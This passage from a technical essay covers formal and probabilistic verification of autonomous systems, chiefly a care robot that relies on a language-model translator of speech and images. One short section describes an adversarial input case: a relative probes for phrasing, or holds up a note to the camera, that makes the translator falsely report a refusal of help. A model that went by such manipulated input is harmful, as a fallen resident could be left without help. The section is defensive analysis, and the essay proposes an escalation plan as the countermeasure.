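Their main case is an aircraft that lands using a camera, starting 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point. The conditions are the brightness of the scene and the angle of the sun. An algorithm computes every position the aircraft could reach if its perception obeyed the contract. If some lie outside the safe corridor, it divides the starting positions into smaller groups, drops conditions in which perception is poor, and builds a new contract. After 12 rounds it reached a contract that kept the aircraft in the corridor. The excluded conditions included one that surprised the team, in which overall brightness was normal but sun glare hid the runway markings.

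The contract contained 92.4 per cent of the sampled observations. In 30 simulated landings under the permitted conditions, it contained 98.6 per cent, and all the landings were safe. Eight of ten landings under excluded conditions were unsafe. This is good evidence that the contract describes something real, but the safety proof assumes that every observation conforms to it. Li and colleagues add that the measured rate is meaningful only if the aircraft meets conditions distributed like those in the sample.

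A contract of this kind starts from the true state, which a running system doesn't know. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, therefore reverse it. For an observation y, the preimage of the contract is the set of all true states that could have produced it:

`M⁻¹(y) = { x : y ∈ M(x) }`

The controller then acts as if the riskiest safe state in this set were the true one. For example, if the camera system reports that the car ahead is 40 metres away, but the true distance could be anywhere from 31 to 45 metres, the controller drives as if it were 31.

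Miao and colleagues prove that this keeps the vehicle safe if the perception system conforms to the contract, the controller is safe with perfect perception, and any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. In practice, they learned the preimage directly from about 5,000 pairs of true states and observations, using a Bayesian neural network, which returns a range of answers instead of one.

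They tested this in a driving simulator on 54 combinations of road, weather and steering controller. Without correction, the car crashed or left its lane in 45 of them. Correction made it safe in 33 of those 45 (73 per cent) and kept it safe in the other nine. The corrected car took 2.8 per cent longer on average than one with perfect perception. On test data, the true state lay inside the learned set 91.2 per cent of the time. The team traced all 12 remaining failures to moments when the true state lay outside the set, where the proof does not apply.

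Nine of those 12 failures involved the same controller, although all three controllers were safe with perfect perception. Another controller often succeeded on the same road in the same weather. As with the care robot, the harm from a wrong observation seems to depend on what the rest of the system does with it.

### From positions to statements

The definition of a perception contract applies unchanged to a language model, though M(x) has to be a set of outputs rather than a range of numbers. The table of acceptable outputs for Anna's four situations is such a contract. But a language model causes problems when someone tries to build the contract from data.

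Regression relies on nearby inputs giving similar results. A camera that works 500 metres from the runway will probably work at 510, so each sample is evidence about the distances near it. Sentences don't lie along such a scale. An engineer can report how often the translator was right on a collection of recordings, but she can't define a range around a recorded sentence and treat every sentence within it as safe.

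The method of excluding difficult conditions transfers in part. Designers could establish that the translator works only below a certain level of background noise, or only within three metres of the microphone, and have the home treat its output as unreliable otherwise. But much of the variation comes from how residents phrase things, and designers can't exclude a phrase in advance as they could exclude low sun.

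True states are also much easier to obtain for an aircraft. The simulator already has the aircraft's position, so labelling 40,000 samples takes only computing time. People would have to listen to 40,000 utterances to label each one as a refusal or not, and they would disagree about some.

The rule of acting on the riskiest state also runs into difficulty when the possible states require different actions. Suppose the robot believes Anna has fallen but can't tell from her answer whether she is refusing help. Calling violates one requirement if she is refusing, and not calling violates the other if she isn't. Neither state is riskier in the sense that Miao and colleagues need, because no action is right in both. The robot can only do something that is tolerable in both for a short time, such as asking again or alerting a carer, as the plans for `unclear_refusal(anna)` already do.

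A fall is more like a position than a refusal is, because the home can define it physically, for instance as lying on the floor for more than ten seconds, and actors can stage hundreds of falls under different lighting, at different distances and behind different pieces of furniture. A perception contract for `fallen(anna)` therefore looks feasible, even if a language model interprets the pictures. For `refuses_help(anna)`, the home can use the same form of contract, but must support it with a collection of labelled conversations and accept that the collection may not cover new phrasings.

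### Monitoring an assumption during operation

Software may be able to check an assumption while the system runs, even if nobody can prove it in advance. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, argue that this is often the only option, because engineers cannot establish assumptions about an environment before they know which environment it is. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016) reports that a system with a monitor that checked whether the design assumptions still held remained safe in a larger part of its environment than those assumptions covered.

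BDI percepts are well suited to the monitor described in *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024), which checks assumptions about true-or-false propositions. A compiler generates the monitor from the robot's task specification. At each step, the monitor checks the current and next values of the propositions against every assumption and lists the assumptions that the step violates. For the care robot, one assumption could be that a fallen resident does not get up and fall again within a few seconds. If the translator reports a fall, then no fall, then another fall within that time, the reports violate the assumption, so at least one of them is false, though the monitor cannot identify which.

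The assumption that the translator never misses a refusal is harder to monitor, because a monitor that reads the percepts receives only the translator's interpretation of Anna's words, and a missed refusal does not appear there. Sokolsky and colleagues describe a milder form of this problem in ordinary software, where an input library may reformat data before the component receives it. They add a verification step to ensure that the monitor's alarms correspond to real violations of the assumption. That step is possible for a library with a known conversion, but not for a language model. Zheng and colleagues point out more generally that some verified properties cannot be monitored because they depend on hidden states, on the future, or on information unavailable during operation.

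The robot needs a source of information that bypasses the translator. For falls, this could be a pressure sensor in the floor. For refusals, Anna could wear a wristband with a button that cancels a call. The robot would announce the call and wait before dialling, and ordinary code would pass the button press on as a percept. The requirement would then depend on the assumption that a resident who objects can press the button, which carers can check with each resident. That assumption will be false for someone who is confused or has broken her wrist, so the robot would still need the translator to detect spoken refusals.

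Carers could also listen to a sample of recordings the next day and compare them with the percepts in the log. They would find missed refusals that no automatic monitor could detect. This would be too late to help with those calls, but a translator that misses many refusals could still be withdrawn.

A monitor is useful only if the system can respond safely to its alarms. The aircraft can stop on the taxiway, but stopping is not safe for the care robot when someone is on the floor, so it should fetch someone to help when an assumption is violated.

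### Does an assumption only rename the problem?

A sceptic could say that this proves very little. The home asked whether the robot would call an ambulance against a resident's wishes, and learned that it will not, provided that the translator never misses a refusal. Nobody can prove that a language model will never miss one, so the home's question remains unanswered. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which deals with commitments by AI agents, states that in general a proof can show that a system fits a model, but not that the model fits the world.

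The formal definitions strengthen the objection. In *ScenicProver* (2025), a tool for verifying systems with learned components, a run satisfies a contract if the assumption implies the guarantee, `A ⇒ G`. This implication is true whenever the assumption is false. A care robot with a broken microphone misses every refusal, so the assumption is false in every run in which Anna refuses. The robot therefore satisfies the contract, even though it would call an ambulance every time it saw her on the floor, whether or not she refused.

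The best reply is that the home can use the assumption to decide what to test. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, define an assumption as a statement that observation could refute. If it is true of a particular system and its surroundings, a guarantee about the model also applies to the real system. They collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on computer-controlled physical systems, and found that researchers often leave assumptions about perception underspecified and rarely state those about neural networks at all. They recommend describing such assumptions precisely and testing them. The assumption that "the translator never misses a refusal" is already better than usual by that standard, because a recording of one missed refusal would refute it.

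Deriving the two assumptions also changes which recordings the home should collect. To test the requirement about refusals, it needs recordings of refusals, including whispered and indirect ones, some from people on the floor and some with the television on. Ten thousand recordings of quiet evenings would raise the translator's accuracy score without testing this requirement. To test the requirement about help, the home needs recordings of falls and of what people say when they have fallen and want help, since a false report of refusal would leave them without it. An engineer who had not derived the two assumptions would probably put all the recordings into one test set and calculate one average.

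Tests will almost certainly find a missed refusal eventually, which will show that the assumption is false. The home can replace it with an assumption about how often the translator misses a refusal, and can make separate assumptions for different circumstances. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes a safety contract for each situation in which a learned component operates, such as day and night. Engineers express their confidence in each contract as a degree of belief, and can use what they have established about a perception component as evidence for the assumptions of the components that depend on it.

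Some assumptions will still lack enough evidence. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* recommends that the parties agree on which of these to accept, who is responsible for them, and what happens if they fail. The care home and the supplier of the translator could, for example, agree that the supplier is responsible for missed refusals in a quiet room and the home for keeping the microphone working.

The sceptic is right about predicates with no agreed meaning, such as `distressed(anna)`. If a proof assumes that reports of Anna's distress are correct, the home cannot test that assumption until it decides whose judgement counts.

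## How can measured error rates be turned into a probability of violation?

The care home can test its translator to learn how often the translator misses a fall or reports a refusal Anna did not make. Probabilistic model checking combines these rates with a model of the agent and its surroundings to calculate how likely the whole system is to break a requirement. This probability is only as accurate as the model, and some simplifications distort it far more than others.

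### Markov chains, decision processes and PRISM

A Markov chain consists of a set of states, an initial state and, for each state, the probability of moving to each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how the system got there. If the past matters, the modeller has to store it in the state, for example as a count of how many times the robot has looked.

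In a Markov decision process, some states also offer a choice of several options, each with its own probabilities for the next state. The model does not specify how likely each option is. An option may represent a plan the agent could select, or something whose probability nobody can estimate, such as whether Anna will want help. The probability of an outcome therefore depends on which options are chosen, so the analysis gives both the lowest and the highest possible probability.

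PRISM is a model checker for both kinds of model. Its properties use F for the operator ◇ ("at some point") and add an operator P for probability:

- `P>=0.99 [F help]` is true if help comes at some point with a probability of at least 99 per cent.
- `P=? [F help]` asks for the probability itself.
- `Pmin=? [F help]` and `Pmax=? [F help]` ask for the lowest and highest values in a decision process.

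### The care robot's confusion matrix

A confusion matrix counts how often a system reports each possible state for each true state. Dividing each count by its row total gives the probability of moving from a true state of the world to a set of beliefs.

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that the translator misses 4 per cent of falls. When Anna is not refusing help, it reports a refusal 2 per cent of the time, and when she is refusing, it misses this 5 per cent of the time. If errors about falls and refusals are independent, the rows for a fallen Anna are:

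| True state | `fallen` alone | `fallen` and `refuses_help` | `refuses_help` alone | `none` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallen, not refusing | 94.08% | 1.92% | 0.08% | 3.92% |
| Fallen, refusing | 4.80% | 91.20% | 3.80% | 0.20% |

The robot's plans add no uncertainty, because it calls for help exactly when it receives `fallen(anna)` alone. If every call brings help, one look leads to help in 0.96 × 0.98 = 94.08 per cent of cases in which Anna wants it. When she refuses help, the robot still receives `fallen(anna)` alone with a probability of 4.8 per cent, and its call is then a violation.

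The home may not know how many residents refuse. In a decision process, it can treat Anna's wish as a choice with no assigned probability and calculate the lowest probability of a correct response across her possible wishes. That minimum is 94.08 per cent, and it applies when Anna does not refuse. When she does refuse, the robot correctly avoids calling 95.2 per cent of the time.

Whether the two kinds of error are independent hardly affects the result. A wanted call fails if either error occurs, so it fails in at most 4 + 2 = 6 per cent of cases. If every false refusal coincides with a missed fall, it fails in only 4 per cent. The probability of help is therefore between 94 and 96 per cent.

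A full model also needs rows for the times when Anna has not fallen, because even rare false alarms add up when the robot looks once a minute.

### Translating a BDI program into a probabilistic model

An engineer can write this model by hand for a robot with three plans. Izzo, Qu and Veres (2018) automated the step for larger agents in *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning*. Their Limited Instruction Set Agent (LISA) is a simplified version of Jason, and a script can translate LISA programs into PRISM models.

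In each reasoning cycle, a Jason agent selects one event to handle and one intention to advance. A LISA agent handles all current events and advances every active plan by one step, so the model doesn't need to include those selections. Each state of the model contains the agent's beliefs, the latest changes to them, and the step that each plan has reached. The only choice left is which plan to use when several fit the same event.

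Izzo and colleagues prove that any LISA agent can be modelled as a decision process if the designer supplies probabilities for the percepts and for the feedback from actions. The agent can be modelled as a Markov chain if no two plans share both a triggering event and a context. That condition seems slightly too weak, because two different contexts can be true at once. Plans for the same event need contexts that exclude one another, as those of the care robot's three original plans do.

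Their case study is an unmanned vessel that searches an area for mines. If the sea is too rough, it waits for instructions. If it has missed part of the area, it can return at once or at the end of the mission. The team wrote two versions of the program, each with ten plans, and asked for the minimum probability of completing the mission within 100 steps:

| Model | States | Time to build | Time to check | Probability |
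|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision process | 270,268 | 38.1 seconds | 1.9 seconds | 0.6357 |
| Markov chain | 157,072 | 38.1 seconds | 2.1 seconds | 0.6389 |

Since building the model takes most of the time, the team proposes to build it once and let the agent query it during the mission. The agent could then choose the plan most likely to succeed.

The designer specified the rates in this model and did not measure them. In the published part of the program, the sea becomes too rough with a probability of 0.5, and the operators then tell the vessel to continue with a probability of 0.6 or to abort with a probability of 0.4. The model has variables for the agent's beliefs and plans but none for the actual sea or the mines. The figure of 64 per cent is therefore belief-relative, and it would be the same if the vessel's sonar missed half the mines.

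### Chance in the world instead of in the percepts

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) modelled the uncertainty as part of the robot's environment. They studied an earlier version of the ethical layer that Bremner and colleagues verified.

The model was a five-by-five grid with a hole in the centre. A robot and two humans started along one side, and the robot had to reach a goal on the other. At each step, each human had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole. The robot could protect a human by intercepting them, and it perceived everything correctly.

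AJPF proved that if the robot believes a human is in danger and believes it has a safe path to that human, it never comes to believe that the human has fallen into the hole. Dennis and colleagues could not prove that no human ever falls, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the human it needed to reach. They then exported the model from AJPF to PRISM. In that model, the first human never fell, and the second fell with probability 0.71875 (23/32). They attributed the high probability to the robot's first move, which always took it to a far corner.

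An earlier experiment with small wheeled robots, two of them standing in for humans, gave a different picture:

| | PRISM model | Physical robots |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human safe | 100% | about 58% |
| Both humans safe | 28% | 9% |

The team explains that the grid was much cruder than the laboratory. The robot in the model could reach any square in a single step, and the humans moved at random, whereas the physical "humans" moved steadily towards the hole and differed only slightly in starting time and direction. PRISM calculated exact probabilities for the model, in which rescue was much easier than in the laboratory.

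The export from AJPF would also suit the care robot. An engineer could keep the robot's verified program and replace its environment, which tries all four combinations of percepts, with one that assigns each combination a probability from the confusion matrix.

### The taxiing aircraft as a Markov chain

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, connected a measured confusion matrix to a model of the world. They studied the taxiing aircraft for which they also computed weakest assumptions. Instead of working out what TaxiNet must do, they used what it did on test pictures. These are the results for heading:

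| True heading | Pictures | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

A similar matrix covers five positions, from far left to far right of the centre line. Each step of the chain then works like this:

1. The row for the true position gives the probability of each estimated position.
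2. The row for the true heading gives the probability of each estimated heading.
3. The controller turns the two estimates into a command to go left, right or straight on.
4. The command changes the true position and heading, which determine the rows for the next step.

The first two steps can be worked out by hand from the published model. The aircraft starts on the line and pointing straight ahead, so any turn is a mistake. The probabilities of the combinations of estimates that lead to a right turn add up to 26.6 per cent. That turn leaves the aircraft to the right of the line and pointing right. The controller then has a 3.7 per cent probability of turning right again, which takes the heading beyond the permitted 35 degrees. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a violation in about 1 per cent of journeys by the second step. Nearly all of this risk comes from right turns, because the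 network recognises a left heading much more reliably than a right one.

PRISM answered such questions for 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second. The chain is small because its size depends on the number of possible estimates, not on the network that produces them. An engineer could therefore treat a language model of any size the same way, as long as it has few possible outputs.

The 0 per cent in the table means that none of the 2,101 pictures with a left heading was read as a right heading. The chain therefore treats this error as impossible, although it may only be rare. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that a formal proof about the network could rule out such errors. They also treat errors in position and heading as independent, and note that one matrix for both together would be more precise.

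### Looking more than once

The team also tested a guard that examines the network's internal values and rejects pictures on which the network is likely to be wrong. The guard accepted 82.1 per cent of the pictures, and accuracy on heading rose from 70 to 76 per cent among those. After a rejection the system takes another picture, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. In the model, each picture independently has a 17.9 per cent chance of rejection, so the probability of ten rejections in a row is about three in a hundred million.

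However, pictures taken moments apart show the same taxiway in the same light. If glare caused the first rejection, it will probably cause the next nine as well. The very small probability of aborting therefore depends on the assumption that rejections are independent, which testing on individual pictures cannot support.

The care robot raises the same problem when it looks at a fallen Anna three times. If the looks are independent, this PRISM model describes them:

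```
dtmc
module watch
  looks : [0..3] init 0;
  seen  : bool init false;
  [] !seen & looks<3 -> 0.96 : (seen'=true) + 0.04 : (looks'=looks+1);
  [] seen | looks=3  -> true;
endmodule
```

The query `P=? [F looks=3]` gives the probability that all three looks miss the fall, which is 0.04³ = 0.000064, or one fall in 15,625. But if the model makes the same mistake on the same scene each time, the probability stays at 0.04, which is 625 times higher. The chain represents both cases the same way because its state records how many looks have failed but not why.

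The true figure is probably in between, because scenes differ in difficulty. Let q be the chance of missing a fall in one scene, and suppose that repeated looks at that scene are independent. The probability of three misses is then the average of q³ over all scenes, which is at least the cube of the average q and at most the average q. Assuming full independence therefore gives the lowest figure possible with an average error of 4 per cent.

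Suppose that in 3 per cent of falls Anna lies behind the sofa, where the translator never recognises a fall, and that it misses about 1 per cent of other falls. The average miss rate is still about 4 per cent, but 3 per cent of falls are still missed after three looks. A fall that the translator has missed once has a 75 per cent chance of being missed again, compared with 4 per cent if the looks were independent. Testing sequences of looks instead of single pictures could reveal this. Adding a variable for whether Anna is behind the sofa would then correct the PRISM model.

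A language model's errors will probably repeat. At temperature 0, the model picks the most probable token every time, so an identical input should give the same answer. A higher temperature adds variety, but if the model gives `fallen(anna)` a probability of only 1 per cent for a particular picture, at least one of three attempts will produce it only about 3 per cent of the time. Rewording the question changes the input, but not the picture or what the model learned in training.

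In a related experiment, *ViPlan* had models judge predicates from pictures at temperature 0. In one version, when an action failed or the model judged it impossible, the next prompt included the model's earlier answers and a warning that some might be wrong. The models completed 47 per cent of the toy-block tasks with or without this addition, and 5 per cent of the household tasks with it compared with 4 per cent without. These results give little reason to expect that asking again will correct an error, although the experiment did not measure how often a particular error recurred.

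Repeated looks can also do harm. If Anna has fallen and refuses help, each look has a 4.8 per cent chance of causing a call. With three independent looks, the chance of at least one call against her wishes rises to

`1 − 0.952³ = 13.7 per cent`

If the translator makes the same error every time, the probability stays at 4.8 per cent. Assuming that errors are independent is therefore optimistic for detecting falls but pessimistic for respecting refusals, so an engineer who wants a cautious estimate has to make a different assumption for each requirement.

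### How accurate are current translators?

Small errors also add up over a task in which each step relies on new predicates. For GPT-5.2 on the toy-block tasks, *ViPlan* gives these results:

| Difficulty | Predicates judged correctly | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 99% | 96% |
| Medium | 99% | 76% |
| Hard | 98% | 36% |

A task in the benchmark could require up to 120 predicate judgements. If each had an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, all 120 would be right only about 30 per cent of the time. Newer models may well do better, but a translator for a robot that monitors continuously has to make far more than 120 judgements.

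In the household scenes, which are closer to a care home, the five open models chosen for the main comparison judged between 59 and 79 per cent of predicates correctly when they received the reminder. Accuracy varied with the model, the difficulty and whether the model reasoned step by step first. The researchers gave the models the correct values for everything outside the camera's view, which a robot would not have.

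These averages are not enough for a probabilistic model, which needs separate error rates for true and false predicates. The two rates can differ greatly. According to *ViPlan*, some models have a strong tendency to answer "yes" and others nearly always answer "no". As a translator for `fallen(anna)`, a model that tends to answer "yes" would raise constant false alarms, and one that nearly always answers "no" would miss most falls. The researchers measured accuracy separately for true and false predicates but left those figures out of the paper.

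For text, the averages from Gatti and colleagues' ChatBDI tests are similarly limited because they do not show which predicates the models confused. The home would have to build its own confusion matrix from labelled recordings of its residents.

### Uncertainty in the rates

A measured rate is an estimate. If the translator missed 4 of 100 staged falls, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from 1.1 to 9.9 per cent. If it reported 2 false refusals in 100 tests, the interval runs from 0.2 to 7.0 per cent. If both true rates are at the upper ends of their intervals, one look leads to help in about 84 per cent of cases, rather than the 94 per cent calculated from the measured rates.

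For the taxiing aircraft, Păsăreanu and colleagues used a tool called FACT to account for such uncertainty in the final probability. This made the calculation much slower, and they obtained results for at most four steps within a two-hour limit.

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) instead builds the uncertainty into the model. It uses an interval Markov decision process, in which each transition has a lowest and a highest probability. The model checker uses the values in these ranges that are worst for safety. The result is that, with confidence 1 − α in the data, the system is safe with a probability of at least 1 − β.

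One of their test systems is a simulated agent that must reach a target within 100 steps without hitting a barrier. It knows its own position but receives noisy estimates of the target's. The team divided the area into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates in each. At 95 per cent confidence, the guaranteed probability of success was 0.69 when the agent started in the far corner and 0.84 when it started close to the target.

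Such guarantees can be very cautious. In the team's tests under familiar conditions, the agent succeeded in every run, but the model guaranteed only a 58 per cent chance of success. The guarantee also depends on how finely the engineer divides the space. For the same agent, it was 3.6 per cent with tiles one unit wide and 69.5 per cent with tiles 0.75 units wide. A low figure may therefore be due more to a coarse model than to a dangerous system.

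The second system was a simulated car that has to gain momentum to climb a hill, with a neural network estimating its position from noisy images. The team reports a guarantee of 0.9991 from two starting states, but in both the car starts near the goal, at or close to its maximum speed.

### When conditions change after testing

Both approaches need data from the conditions in which the system will operate. Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that those conditions do not change. For the care robot, a translator that misses 4 per cent of falls by day might miss 20 per cent at night. One look would then lead to help in 78 per cent of cases at night, even if the average over all test recordings was much better. The home could use a separate matrix for each condition and treat the time of day as a choice in a decision process, so that PRISM reports the worse case.

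That works only for changes somebody has thought of. Peper and colleagues therefore add a validation step, in which engineers collect data in the new setting and calculate the probability that the new error rates lie within the model's intervals. The engineers start by treating every set of rates as equally likely, update this belief with the new counts, and draw random sets of rates from the resulting distribution. The share of these sets that falls inside the intervals is the confidence that the old model still applies.

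In the target-reaching task, this confidence was 65 to 78 per cent for four data sets from unchanged conditions. It was 0 in all ten environments where the estimates had a large systematic error, and the agent succeeded in 2.5 to 50.5 per cent of runs there. The method separated the two groups perfectly, but the team had excluded smaller errors because it could not say clearly whether those environments lay outside the model. A slowly deteriorating microphone might produce errors in this excluded range for months.

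The reported confidence is also the median over all tiles. The team chose it because tiles with little data made the minimum unreliable, but the median can be good even when almost half of the tiles match poorly. In a care home, the situations with the least data would probably include falls, which matter most.

### Inputs written to deceive

Using an average error rate assumes that nobody chooses inputs to exploit the translator's mistakes. Suppose only one ordinary remark in 10,000 makes the translator wrongly report `refuses_help(anna)`. A relative who doesn't want an ambulance at the house could still try different phrases until one causes this error, then repeat it after every fall. The error rate for that phrase may be close to 100 per cent, and a test set of ordinary conversations would probably not contain it. A note placed in front of the camera could have a similar effect on a model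 that reads text in images.

A decision process models such a person's input as a choice rather than a random event. If any available input reliably produces the false refusal, the highest probability that the robot fails to call is close to 1, whatever the average rate. The calculation then adds little to AJPF's original analysis, which already allows any combination of percepts at any time.

The engineer can instead look for a property that holds whatever the translator outputs about refusals. The original robot asks again as long as it believes that Anna has fallen and refuses help, so the relative could keep it asking indefinitely. The engineer could add a plan that alerts a human carer after the second refusal and have AJPF check that the alert always follows if the robot continues to believe `fallen(anna)`. To prevent the alert, the relative would then have to falsify the camera's input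 as well as the microphone's.

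## What happens when the translation leaves out a morally relevant fact?

An important fact can be lost before it reaches the agent even if nobody deceives the translator. A *missing report* occurs when the translator omits a fact that the vocabulary has a predicate for. A *missing predicate* occurs when the vocabulary has no predicate for the fact, so even a perfect translator could not report it.

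If Anna has fallen and refuses an ambulance but the translator delivers only `fallen(anna)`, the robot calls for help, because under negation as failure it takes the missing report of her refusal to mean she did not refuse.

Now suppose she hit her head as she fell. She no longer knows where she is, and she tells the robot to leave her alone. The translator correctly delivers `fallen(anna)` and `refuses_help(anna)`, and the robot asks her again, as its verified plans require. She refuses again, and the robot keeps asking while her condition gets worse. The robot also needed a predicate for her confusion, but none exists.

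| | Missing report | Missing predicate |
|---|---|---|
| What the translator delivers | `fallen(anna)` | `fallen(anna)` and `refuses_help(anna)` |
| What the robot does | Calls against her wishes | Keeps asking a confused person |
| Would a perfect translator prevent this? | Yes | No |

### Why exhaustive checking finds neither fault

AJPF examines the case in which `fallen(anna)` arrives alone, but it finds no error because calling is correct for a resident who has fallen and has not refused. An engineer can still include the translation error in the analysis by adding an assumption about missed refusals.

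Anna's confusion never enters the analysis. Let α(w) be the set of percepts that a perfect translator delivers in situation w. Then

`α(lucid refusal) = α(confused refusal) = {fallen(anna), refuses_help(anna)}`

If the robot's earlier beliefs are also the same, its program receives the same input and has the same options in both situations. Anna should have her way in one and get help in the other, so no plan library that uses only these predicates can reliably do the right thing in both. AJPF checks every combination of the declared predicates, but it checks these two situations as a single case because they produce the same combination.

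The requirement has the same gap. The home asked that the robot never call against a refusal, and the robot meets that requirement. Tests of the translator would not reveal the gap either, because anyone who labels the recording with the declared predicates will count the translation as correct. To find a missing predicate, someone has to describe situations in ordinary language and ask carers whether two situations that the robot represents identically need the same response.

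### Moral settings that depend on the context

Some verified agents adjust their moral reasoning to their circumstances, which makes them depend even more on the facts they receive. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) describes one such agent, JUNO, built for a smart home. JUNO combines a BDI-like reasoning cycle with HERA, a program that determines which actions are morally permissible.

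HERA can apply several moral theories. Its utilitarian version adds up the numerical values of each action's consequences and permits only the actions with the highest total. Its Kantian version forbids treating a person only as a means. If a step towards a goal affects someone, at least one of the action's goals must benefit that person.

The theory stays fixed while the agent runs, and the context changes the information it works with. A context specification is a pair

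`⟨φ, f⟩`

in which φ is a guard, a condition on the agent's beliefs such as `night ∧ awake`, and f is an update that applies when the guard is true. An update can change the value of a consequence or who is affected by it, and it can add goals and background facts. In each cycle the agent collects percepts, returns to its default settings and applies every update whose guard is true. HERA then works out the permissible actions, and the agent carries out one of them.

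For example, the agent can turn on the games console to keep noisy children quiet. Both the utilitarian and Kantian versions do this when a parent wants to wrap Christmas presents, because the children will benefit from the presents. When the parent wants to watch television, only the utilitarian version does it. In the model, the children gain nothing from the parent's programme, so the Kantian version rejects using them this way.

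Dennis and colleagues expected users to change these settings, and wanted to ensure that no change could override basic safety. They used AJPF to prove, for both versions, that an agent that believes there is a fire eventually tries to evacuate the house:

`□(B fire → ◇D evacuate)`

Here D means that the agent has attempted an action. AJPF checked every combination of true and false guards and every order in which they could change. Repeating the check would reveal any new settings that broke the property.

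The proof starts from predicates that Dennis and colleagues describe as "assembled externally to the agent". If the translation omits `fire`, negation as failure makes the guard false and the agent keeps its default settings. Under those settings, leaving the house has a small drawback and no benefit, so the residents stay in a burning house. The property still holds because the agent never believed there was a fire.

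A simpler example in the same paper shows the effect of a missing predicate. An energy-saving system checks the house every ten minutes and turns off a light if doing so has a positive total value. Having the light off is worth 1. Poor visibility is worth −10 in the evening and 0 at night, when people are normally asleep. The system therefore leaves a light on in the evening, when turning it off would score −9, but turns it off at night, when doing so scores 1. A resident who gets up at three in the morning to use the bathroom will be in the dark within ten minutes. The larger case study adds a context for people who are awake at night, in which they benefit from being able to see. A person had to think of adding `awake`, because checking the simpler system would not have revealed that it was missing.

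The paper's ethics statement raises the question of who takes part in designing such a system and who is left out. The choice of participants affects the system's vocabulary as well as its values. A design team of managers and programmers might not ask for a predicate for confusion, but night staff who have cared for residents after a fall probably would.

### Do language models notice what matters?

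A language model can read an entire conversation, so it might notice facts that the designers left out, but it might also miss facts they included. The evidence on both possibilities is mixed and comes from tests of moral reasoning in text, not tests of translators for robots.

In the workshop paper *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment*, Kwon, Levine and Tenenbaum (2023) used a language model to extract morally relevant features from a story, and a symbolic model to predict from those features how people would judge it. In the full paper of the same title, Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2024) tested this with GPT-4 on 148 stories about breaking three rules about queues, other people's property and jumping into a swimming pool.

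The researchers compared two ways of choosing the features. GPT-4 either read all the stories about a rule and listed the features itself, or answered set questions that they took from moral psychology. For the pool, the questions included whether the splash would ruin some nearby artwork and how much the child needed to jump. The table gives the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 100.

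| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 83.2 |
| GPT-4 chooses the features and gives their values | 83.6 |
| Researchers choose the features, GPT-4 gives their values | 84.3 |
| Researchers choose the features, people give their values | 88.3 |

Extracting features hardly improved the classification, but it cut the average error in the estimated share of people who would approve from 0.29 to 0.10. The error fell partly because the researchers had fitted the symbolic models, but not GPT-4 alone, to human judgements. Feature values supplied by people gave the best results, so GPT-4 probably lost or distorted some information that mattered. The features were also easy to notice, since each story was only a few sentences long and contained little else.

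Most research shares this limitation. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral abilities of language models. Almost all used cases in which an author had already selected and highlighted the relevant facts. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar compare this to doing 99 per cent of the work for the model and then testing it on the last 1 per cent. They judged that only one paper gave models a raw stream of information and required them to pick out what mattered. Three papers tested whether a model could tell when it needed more information.

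These tests omit the task that the care robot faces. The robot must watch Anna for hours while almost nothing morally important happens, and notice without being told when her speech begins to slur.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), by members of the same group, tested the effect of pre-packaging. Six language models and a group of ordinary people analysed moral stories, and other people then compared pairs of answers without being told who had written them. With 12 stories from published research, four of the models identified the relevant features significantly better than the human participants, and the other two did about as well. The team then prepared 12 new stories that mixed relevant details with irrelevant ones and left out morally loaded words. On these stories, three models did significantly worse than people, and none did significantly better.

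The differences were modest. The lowest-scoring model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a coefficient of −0.35 on the team's scale, which means that its answer would beat the human one in about 41 per cent of comparisons. In both experiments, the researchers picked the best of several human answers for each story but used the first answer from each model, which favoured the people. The new stories differed from the old ones in more than their irrelevant details, so the experiment does not isolate the cause of the decline. Newer models have since replaced all six.

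Irrelevant text can also change a model's verdict. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, placed short stories, such as one about a foul smell, before unrelated moral choices. Even when one option was clearly right, unpleasant stories lowered Llama 3.2 3B's probability of choosing it by more than 30 percentage points on average. The main effects on GPT-4.1 were not significant in two of the three sets of cases. The care robot's plans determine its action, so a change in the model's verdict matters only if the predicates it produces change too. This experiment did not measure whether they do.

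A later result is more encouraging. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) had eight current models list the morally relevant features of 1,000 stories, with and without distracting material. They used embeddings to match each feature to the closest one listed for the other version of the story, then averaged the similarities. The averages were between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated stories. Distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what the features were about.

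This method could easily overlook the loss of one important fact. Suppose a model lists ten features of the story without distractions. With distractions it lists nine of them again, each with a similarity of 0.86, and drops the tenth, which is that the resident seems confused. If the closest remaining item has a similarity of only 0.61, the average is still

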